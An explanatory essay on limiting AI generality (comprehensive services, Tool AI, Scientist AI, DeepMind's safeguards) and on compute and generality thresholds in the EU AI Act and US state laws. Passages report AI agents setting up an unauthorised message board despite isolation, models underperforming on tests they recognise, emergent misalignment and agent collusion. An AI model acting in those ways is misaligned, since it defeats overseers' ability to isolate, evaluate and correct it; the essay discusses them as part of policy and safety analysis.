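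Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it does not work for tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up without precise knowledge. Filtering is also poorly suited to most of the abilities that loss of control would require. Text that could teach planning, persuasion or deception includes novels, emails and history books, and a filter strict enough to remove it all would make the model much less useful. Removing virology does little to prevent loss of control, whereas a beam analyser would lack nearly all the necessary abilities.

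Whether a narrow system can match a general one in a demanding field may depend on what generality consists of. Michaud and colleagues think that if a general model is a large collection of separate mechanisms, developers should be able to transfer the ones they need. If most of the model's abilities come from a single algorithm, a strong but narrow system could be much harder to build. The experiments with removable parts show that knowledge of a field can be separated fairly well, but they provide little evidence about whether reasoning, which many fields share, can be separated too.

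Michaud and colleagues found that pruning a general model into a specialist took less data than distilling a new one, but pruning may not be the safer method. A pruned model inherits its weights from the general model and may keep traces of other skills, as the parity networks did. A distilled model learns only from its teacher's outputs on the training text, so one distilled on Python alone should pick up much less about Roman history or medicine. Michaud and colleagues did not check which method left fewer traces of other skills.

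## Proposals to limit generality

A developer can make a narrow system by filtering training data or distilling one skill from a larger model, but a single system that does everything is more convenient than many specialized ones. Some researchers have therefore designed alternatives to AGI that would keep most of its usefulness and still give people access to a very wide range of abilities. Comprehensive AI services limit each component's task, Tool AI avoids a dangerous combination of properties, and Scientist AI has broad knowledge but no goals.

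### Comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how AI could reach superhuman ability at every task without any superintelligent agent. The AI would consist of services, which Sotala (2020) defines as AI systems that deliver bounded results for a task using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation. A translation service may use a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and psychology, because all of it can improve a translation. But its task ends once it has produced the text, and a developer who optimises it for quality and speed will remove any computation that doesn't help it translate.

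Some services build other services. If a clinic requests a program that reads X-rays, development services interpret the request, clarify it with the clinic, suggest designs, and build and test the program. AI research also consists of tasks, so services could automate it too. The technology could then improve itself faster and faster without any single system rewriting itself.

Drexler says that the "comprehensive" in the name covers as much as the "general" in AGI. The proposal restricts each component's task, resources and running time, but not what the whole collection can do. This lets engineers intervene at many points, by controlling what information a component receives, resetting it, or having independent systems criticise its proposals. A single agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. In Drexler's version, separate services model cells and develop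 techniques, while people decide on budgets and clinical trials.

Drexler meant this partly as a forecast, and large language models did not fit it well. He writes in an update four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas one general model now translates, summarises and writes code. He replies that people can still give a general model short, focused jobs. That is true, but the model keeps all its other abilities, so this limits only how people use it.

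### Tool AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. He defines Tool AI as any system that people can control to a degree that matches its power, and that either lacks at least one of these properties or has all three only as a combination of understandable parts. He proposes stricter rules for systems that have more of the three properties.

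| Strong properties | Aguirre's example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A bot that bids in auctions | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on use |
| Generality | A small language model | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on use |
| Intelligence | AlphaGo | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on use |
| Autonomy and generality | A limited personal assistant | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
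| Autonomy and intelligence | A self-driving car | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| Generality and intelligence | An "oracle" that only answers questions | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Full AGI | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limit on risk, and a kill switch nobody can remove |

The developer of a system with all three properties would also face strict liability, which means paying for any harm the system does even if nobody was careless. American law already applies strict liability to explosives. Every company responsible for the system would be liable, and executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability, which requires fault, by showing that the system is weak, narrow, passive, small or reliably controllable.

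Aguirre would also ban any system that was trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (about 50 times his estimate for GPT-4) or that runs at more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

Counting properties is a rough guide to danger. Aguirre says that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if narrow and passive. He also acknowledges that improving one property tends to improve the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. His definition of strong autonomy allows for this by including any system that people can easily make autonomous. By these definitions, GPT-6 Astra arguably has all three properties, so the strictest rules would already apply to a commercial product.

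### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would understand the world without trying to change it. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. They argue that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing one should prevent most loss-of-control risks. As a precaution, they would restrict two by giving Scientist AI no goals and allowing it only to estimate probabilities.

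One component, the world model, would suggest theories that explain the available data. Another, the inference machine, would combine the theories' predictions according to how probable each theory is. Suppose trees are dying in a valley, and the evidence makes drought 70% likely as the cause and disease 30%. If drought would spread the damage to the next valley with a probability of 10%, and disease with a probability of 60%, the answer is

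0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25

A system that settled on drought as the best theory would say 10% and be far too confident.

Bengio and colleagues worry that a model trained to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives, such as the wish to survive. Scientist AI would treat most text as evidence about whoever wrote it. A brochure that calls a factory safe would enter the training data as "the company said that the factory is safe", and the system would estimate separately whether the factory is safe.

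The main progress in 2026 was theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if it never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it. Intuitively, a predictor could cause a disaster only by understating the danger in many answers at once, and nothing in its training would push it to do so.

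The proof assumes that coordinated errors of this kind are rare, but a single underlying fault could cause them all, as it could when many sectors use the same model. The assumption is plausible for deliberate deception but less so for shared ignorance. The proof does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

The design is also incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues state what the step that converts raw text into labelled claims must achieve but give no algorithm for it. *AI Safety* (September 2026) treats the predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

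### Joining the parts into an agent

A few lines of ordinary software could turn Scientist AI into part of an agent. The software queries Scientist AI for the action an agent would take to achieve some goal, carries out that action, feeds back the result and repeats. The combined system then pursues the goal, even though Scientist AI has no goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could do this on purpose or by accident.

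The same objection applies to services. Each request to a planning, coding or payment service may finish within a minute, but a program can keep calling these services one after another for a year. Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that combined services might come to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a second copy of Scientist AI can act as a guardrail. In the 2026 version, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm if the system gives its answer, p₁, and if it stays silent, p₀. It withholds the answer when

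log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a threshold that people choose. With natural logarithms, raising the risk from 1% to 2% gives a difference of 0.70, and raising it from 0.01% to 0.02% gives 0.69. The rule therefore reacts about as strongly to the doubling of a tiny risk as to the doubling of a larger one, which is useful for rare disasters. But it protects nobody from a person who has a copy of the system and switches the guardrail off. Bengio and colleagues say that preventing this takes security measures and laws.

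Drexler relies more on defence. He expects powerful services to exist before dangerous agents do, so people could use those services to detect and contain the agents. He also thinks engineers can prevent collusion by using varied AI systems with different roles and no shared memory. In 2026, OpenAI agents set up an unauthorised message board even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, which shows that attempts to isolate agents can fail. However, these were general agents, not the varied specialists Drexler has in mind.

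Aguirre would let developers combine tools into a broad and capable system if people can understand and control it. He hopes for mathematical proofs of simple properties, such as that a person can always shut the system down. A more modest measure would limit the whole loop as well as each service in it, for example by capping the loop's total spending, running time and number of requests. These caps would limit the damage but also rule out many long jobs that customers want done.

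### Competition from agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs would lose to agents in the market. An agent can act without waiting for a person. If a job has 200 steps and a person spends five minutes approving each, the approvals alone take nearly 17 hours. An agent may also learn better, because it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think.

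Drexler agrees that speed will favour AI control in tasks such as trading and missile defence. For larger decisions, he argues that a system that can make an excellent choice can just as well offer a person several excellent options. Approving a whole plan might take five minutes, while approving each of its 200 steps separately might take 17 hours. Approving only the plan keeps people in charge of the strategy, but the system still carries out the steps alone, so this approach does not resolve Branwen's point about autonomy.

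In reply to the point about learning, Drexler notes that self-driving car makers pool experience from many vehicles and train the software centrally, so no individual car has to learn for itself. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor can help design informative experiments without being an agent. These arguments show that tools can learn a great deal, but not that they would learn as fast as agents.

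The evidence about the market favours Branwen. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading companies were increasingly focused on general agents, and that competition selects for more autonomous systems. In his update, Drexler calls the development of general agents likely, although he still sees no persuasive argument that they are more valuable than task-focused systems. Companies made these choices without facing the liability that Aguirre proposes, so their behaviour does not show how they would respond to it.

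### When general models overtake specialists

Limiting generality would sacrifice little performance if specialised systems were usually better at their own tasks. BloombergGPT suggests that they can lose this advantage quickly. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes it as a 50-billion-parameter language model that Bloomberg trained mainly on financial text. It was more accurate than GPT-3 on financial tasks but less effective on others. GPT-4, a much more complex general model, then outperformed it on financial tasks too.

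Hasan and colleagues explain this with a trade-off between accuracy, A, and generality, G, at a fixed level of hidden complexity. Complexity here includes the effort of building and running a model as well as its technical design. In a simple version of their formula, with complexity written as C,

A² + G² = C

| Model | Complexity C | Generality G | Accuracy A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
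| General model of equal complexity | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| More complex general model | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.73 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a developer can make the best use of a fixed budget by specialising and still lose to a rival with a larger one. Aguirre's limits on computation might therefore help specialists, because a general model could no longer overtake them just by getting larger. Aguirre suggests that a developer with a fixed budget might spend half on general training and half on a narrower range of tasks.

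Newer evidence is mixed on whether specialised systems outperform general ones. Specialised agents ranked highest at operating phones and computers in the OS-SPEAR tests, although the tests left out models like GPT-5. Drexler's update cites a 2023 study in which small models trained for particular tasks outperformed much larger ones. But the language model in Agent Rosetta matched specialised AI on a protein design problem by operating specialised software, which suggests that general and specialised systems will often work together. This improves performance, but it also gives a general agent the abilities of the specialised system.

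### Accepting general systems and adding safeguards

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out the opposing strategy. It assumes that developers will continue to build general systems by roughly the current methods, and that these systems may surpass people. It also assumes that their abilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort. If so, a company can test its safeguards on each generation of models before building and releasing a much stronger one.

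To guard against misuse, DeepMind proposes testing models for dangerous abilities. If a model has them, developers would restrict access to it, train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use and protect its weights from theft. To guard against misalignment, developers would try to train a model with good aims, using AI to help people judge answers they could not assess alone. They would also monitor the model and limit what it can do, in case this training fails.

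This strategy keeps the benefits of general systems and does not depend on every competitor holding back, but the safeguards have to work across uses that nobody can list in advance. In the break-ins of 2026, a misconfiguration let Anthropic's models reach real organisations during a test. Gradual progress gives developers a chance to learn from such failures, but only if the failures are small at first and companies are willing to delay the next model.

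The two strategies can share tools. Scientist AI, for example, could serve as a monitor in DeepMind's second line of defence. Aguirre would allow even AGI if its developer could guarantee that it was safe and controllable. If nobody could guarantee this, he would stop the project, whereas DeepMind's approach is to reduce the risk with the best safeguards available.

### Generality, autonomy and misuse

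Part of the disagreement is about which property makes a system dangerous, and the answer depends on the harm. Autonomy and goals matter most for loss of control, so a very knowledgeable system that only answers questions may be acceptable if that is the concern. The same system could still pose a serious risk of misuse. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could exploit Scientist AI to design a biological weapon or tailor propaganda to influence an election, neither of which a self-driving car could help with, despite its far greater autonomy.

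Removing goals therefore does little to prevent misuse unless somebody also restricts what the system knows or who can use it. Restricting its knowledge to one field would help with both dangers, but it would give up the breadth that makes Scientist AI attractive for research. Bengio and colleagues think people might operate narrow agents safely if the agents' abilities are limited enough, though several such agents could still collude.

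### The benefits of waiting

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter in the web version of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that tools could provide almost everything people want from AGI. Medicine already has biologists and chemists, so better instruments might help more than artificial colleagues. AlphaFold is a good example, and it needed only about a 100,000th of the computation that GPT-4 did. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because people can still build AGI later but may be unable to reverse a disaster. The argument is strong if the risk is large and waiting reduces it, but people who die waiting for a cure would not benefit from AGI built later.

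Drexler's proposal avoids this drawback in principle, because it is meant to provide every service an AGI could. A mathematical proof, for instance, is a bounded result that a computer can check. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem would therefore count as a service, even though the model that produced the proof was general. A job like running a company is harder to treat as a service, because it has no natural end and needs constant decisions. Drexler would divide it into services under human direction, but the work would be slower the more decisions people kept.

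### Enforcing restraint

A company that limits its own systems may lose customers to one that doesn't, so a limit's success depends largely on whether governments can enforce it. Aguirre thinks they can, because advanced chips are scarce and come from few suppliers. ASML makes the machines that etch them, and TSMC manufactures most of them. Chips could carry hardware that lets them connect only to approved chips, or that stops them working when a licence runs out. Timing a chip's replies to messages could also show roughly where it is. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away.

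Aguirre's plan would begin with a pause in the United States. An agreement with China and other countries would follow, with an international agency to verify it. To prevent companies from evading the limit by distillation, the computation counted for a student model would include the computation used to make its teacher.

Better algorithms would weaken the limit over time. Aguirre cites research in which the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI systems, five years of progress would reduce the requirement by a factor of about 98 (2.5⁵). A system that once needed 10²⁷ operations would then need only about 10²⁵, so regulators would have to lower the limit roughly a hundredfold to keep blocking it. The same research found that the cost of a given level of performance fell by about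 30% a year, so many more people would gradually be able to afford such systems.

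## How laws use generality as a threshold

Aguirre's cap on computation would stop developers from building some systems. Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have set milder rules, using computation to decide which developers must document, test and report on their models. Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, the rules for a model also depend on how general it is.

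### Two steps in the EU's AI Act

A model is general-purpose under the EU AI Act if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. A general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Both tests are hard to apply directly, so regulators use proxies.

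| | General-purpose model | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Significant generality, and competence at a wide range of tasks | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models |
| Stand-in | More than 10²³ operations in training, and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | More than 10²⁵ operations in training |
| Main duties | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data | The same, plus model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

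The 10²⁵ figure is in the Act itself. The 10²³ figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind developers but show how the Commission, the EU's executive, intends to enforce the law.

Neither figure is conclusive. A developer whose model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold can argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, but it must supply the evidence. It cannot argue that its safeguards remove the risk. That seems right, since the model would keep its abilities if the safeguards failed. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10²⁵ as carrying systemic risk. The Act's criteria include how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is, which tools it can use and how many users it has.

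### Compute as a stand-in for generality

The Act's introductory text suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The Commission replaced this with training compute, which combines the size of the model with the amount of data. A common estimate is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this formula, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 14 billion parameters after about 1.2 trillion. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's draft had proposed 10²². The Commission raised the figure because its smallest examples were research models from universities and non-profits. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above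 10²³ operations, and possibly 126 more.

Compute has a practical advantage over any test of ability because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A company that expects to cross 10²⁵ must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be before the model exists.

Compute is a poor measure of breadth, though. A developer could spend 10²⁴ operations on a model that only plays chess. The Commission, which calls compute an "imperfect proxy", also requires that a model can generate language, images or video, which excludes the chess model. A model that only transcribes speech, trained with that much compute, would meet both criteria because it generates text, but the guidelines still exclude it because it does a narrow set of tasks. In hard cases, somebody therefore still has to judge what the model can do, which the criteria were supposed to make unnecessary.

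### Measuring generality directly

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published several studies by outside experts on how to make these judgements. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, proposed a direct test of generality. They started from a list of 14 cognitive abilities and kept four domains:

- attention and search
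- comprehension and expression
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

ADeLe gives a model's level in each domain. An assessor then either averages the levels or counts how many domains reach a minimum, such as three out of four.

The two rules can give different results. With a threshold of 4.0, a hypothetical model with levels of 4.1, 4.1, 4.1 and 3.0 passes in three domains, but its average is 3.8. Another with levels of 6.0, 3.9, 3.9 and 3.9 averages 4.4 but passes in only one domain.

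Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers but say that 4.0 appears to capture the models people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. Their results contradict this. The table shows ten of their 15 models. The distilled models are small Qwen models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its much larger model R1.

| Model | Average level | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 |
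|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| Llama-3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 3.68 | Yes | No |
| Llama-3.2, 90 billion | 3.63 | Yes | No |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 2.85 | No | No |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |

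At a threshold of 4.0, GPT-4o and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters both fail, while a distilled model with 14 billion parameters passes. Any threshold low enough to include GPT-4o also includes the distilled model. Using a geometric or harmonic mean doesn't change these results, because each model's levels are fairly even.

The choice of domains may explain the odd ranking. None of the four covers knowledge, which depends mostly on a model's size, and two cover learning and reasoning, where models that write out their reasoning do well. The test also requires competence in only one medium, so GPT-4o's ability to discuss photographs does not raise its score.

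A lower threshold would be more stable. Any threshold from 2.9 to 3.6 selects the same eight of the 15 models, whereas 4.0 falls in the middle of a cluster, where small measurement errors could change which models are selected. But even 2.9 would exclude GPT-3.5-Turbo, a version of the model behind the original ChatGPT, which people used for a very wide range of tasks.

An average level measures capability more than generality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's levels are slightly more even, relative to its average, than o1's, so it fails the test because it is weak in every domain rather than narrow. The Act requires both generality and competence, so a test that combines them is defensible, but a regulator could not use it to distinguish a weak general model from a strong specialist.

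The meaning of "competent" is also unsettled. Burden and colleagues suggest calibrating the scales against people, so that one person in 10 could solve a problem at level 1 and one in 10,000 could solve a problem at level 4. If the existing levels matched that scale, a threshold of 4.0 would be far above ordinary competence. The highest levels would also be hard to check, because finding one person who could solve a level-5 problem would take about 100,000 participants, so Burden and colleagues propose extrapolating from easier problems.

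### Comparing models with a reference model

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a method for the systemic risk test. It combines a model's benchmark scores into one number, using the first principal component to set the weights, and compares that number with the one for a reference model that the regulator chooses. The table gives the weights from the paper's 33-model example and the results of GPT-4o, the reference model.

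| Benchmark | Subject | Weight | GPT-4o's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 2.60 | 73.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 3.27 | 43.9% |
| MATH level 5 | Competition mathematics | 2.30 | 47.6% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 | 90.2% |

A model's score is the weighted sum of its four results, with 100% counting as 1, minus 5.25. With unrounded weights, GPT-4o scores 0.99. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, scored at least that high.

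The results differ from the compute test in both directions. Meta trained Llama-3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the compute formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is well above the threshold for systemic risk, but the model scores only 0.52. DeepSeek-V3 scores 1.83, although it is below the compute threshold. It used 37 billion of its parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An efficient developer can therefore build a stronger model than a rival who uses ten times as much computation.

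The example also shows how easily a benchmark score can go wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The table also lists Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on the hardest mathematics, slightly above o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept with known failures, and a regulator would need much cleaner data. Small errors matter most near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and two more percentage points on GPQA Diamond would have put it above GPT-4o.

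Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time. This keeps the number of regulated models manageable. But a model that can help someone attack a power station does not become less dangerous when a better one appears, and under a rising threshold the extra safety duties could stop applying to the older model.

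### Deliberate underperformance

A developer who wants to avoid these duties has a reason to make its model score badly on the benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways to do this. The developer could train the model to do worse, or run the tests in a way that fails to bring out its full ability.

Their cost-saving measure makes this easier. To avoid running expensive tests on weak models, they suggest excluding any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, then any that scores below 40% on GPQA Diamond or 45% on MATH level 5. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest overall score, 3.11. To bring that score below GPT-4o's by changing only its GPQA Diamond result, OpenAI would have to lower the result from 66% to almost zero. Under the staged procedure, lowering its MMLU-Pro result from 79.2% to just under 65% would be enough to exclude it.

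Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage developers from lowering their models' scores, because customers read the same benchmarks. They would also ban training on the test questions, use statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch cheating, and let a regulator's higher result override the developer's. The override is the strongest measure because it doesn't depend on what the developer wants customers to think. But some models can now distinguish tests from real use, so a model might underperform even when both the developer and the regulator test it honestly.

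### When a modified model counts as new

Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama-3.1-405B, that would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently this large.

The rule spares thousands of small companies from legal duties, but the compute used for a modification is a weak guide to how much it changes a model. DeepSeek made its 14-billion-parameter distilled model by training an existing Qwen model on about 800,000 examples. If each example had 10,000 tokens, the total would be 8 billion, less than 0.05% of the 18 trillion tokens in Qwen's original training. The distilled model scored above GPT-4o on the Joint Research Centre's measure of generality. Betley and colleagues produced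 emergent misalignment with only 6,000 examples.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring the change in behaviour instead. Their preferred method compares the model's levels in the four domains before and after the modification and adds up the differences:

d = Σ |original level − new level|

The distance is 0.8 whether all four levels rise from 4.0 to 4.2 or one rises from 4.0 to 4.8 and the others stay the same. Using only the largest change would distinguish these cases, giving 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second, but Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it captures a series of small changes in the same direction.

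Another method compares the two versions' answers to individual questions, with a correction for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both versions get 80% of four-option questions right. If their answers were independent, they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.71. This method can detect a narrow change that doesn't affect the domain levels, but the result depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses.

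A comparison of ability levels would probably miss emergent misalignment, because the models in Costa and Vicente's experiments did no worse on a test of general knowledge. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of how the model tends to behave, but leave this to future work. They set no threshold for any of their measures.

### The EU rules in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

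Enforcement has started with formal requests for information. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent the first ones on 24 August 2026. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

The threshold of 10²⁵ dates from 2023, and the Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, but says the Commission had given less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the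 Commission had not committed to changing it.

Setting the threshold too low is safer than setting it too high if the AI Office has enough staff to examine every model above it. If the office does not, raising the threshold would let it concentrate on the strongest models, but DeepSeek-V3 shows that a capable model can already fall below the current threshold.

### California, New York and Illinois

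The American state laws apply to a smaller group of developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The law defines a foundation model partly as one designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million.

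New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the same revenue threshold of $500 million and describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as similar. SB 315 also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

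| Law | Trigger for the heaviest duties | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
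| Illinois SB 315 | Being a large frontier developer | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |

Llama-3.1-405B is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below California's for a frontier model. California also applies a revenue test. If two companies earning $600 million and $100 million a year train identical models with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the state's heaviest duties apply only to the first. The test protects small companies from costs they may not be able to afford, but it doesn't measure what a model can do, and a company with little revenue could still publish the weights of a dangerous model.

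### What the thresholds catch and miss

Generality and compute together are a reasonable way to identify the leading companies' models early. Nobody can list these models' uses in advance, so it makes sense to place duties on the developer. Mistakes about the lower EU threshold are also fairly minor, because the developer of a harmless model trained with just over 10²³ operations mainly faces extra paperwork. Mistakes about systemic risk are more serious, whether a model is wrongly included or wrongly left out.

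The thresholds are much less useful for dangerous narrow models. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk of general-purpose models, so the Commission cannot designate a narrow model as posing systemic risk, however much harm it could do. A biological design tool that outputs only protein sequences or structures would normally fall outside these rules. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI, but it does not generate language, images or video, so it would count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines only as an exception.

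The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as medical devices, and these can apply to narrow systems. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the phase of substantive enforcement") (高, 2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed them. They will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The rules also depend on a system's intended use, which may be harmless even when the same system could help someone design a toxin.

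General models can be dangerous without being among the most capable. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) points out that a model with middling scores may still help with cyberattacks or weapons, and proposes adding safety tests as a second trigger. To limit the cost, Vanschoren would give the most expensive tests only to models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. This approach would still miss a weaker general model that its developer describes as an ordinary chatbot.

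A law could instead set a lower threshold for a dangerous field. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such a rule covers some narrow models without burdening harmless ones such as chess programs. But lawmakers have to know which fields are dangerous, and the rule misses specialised tools that need very little computation.
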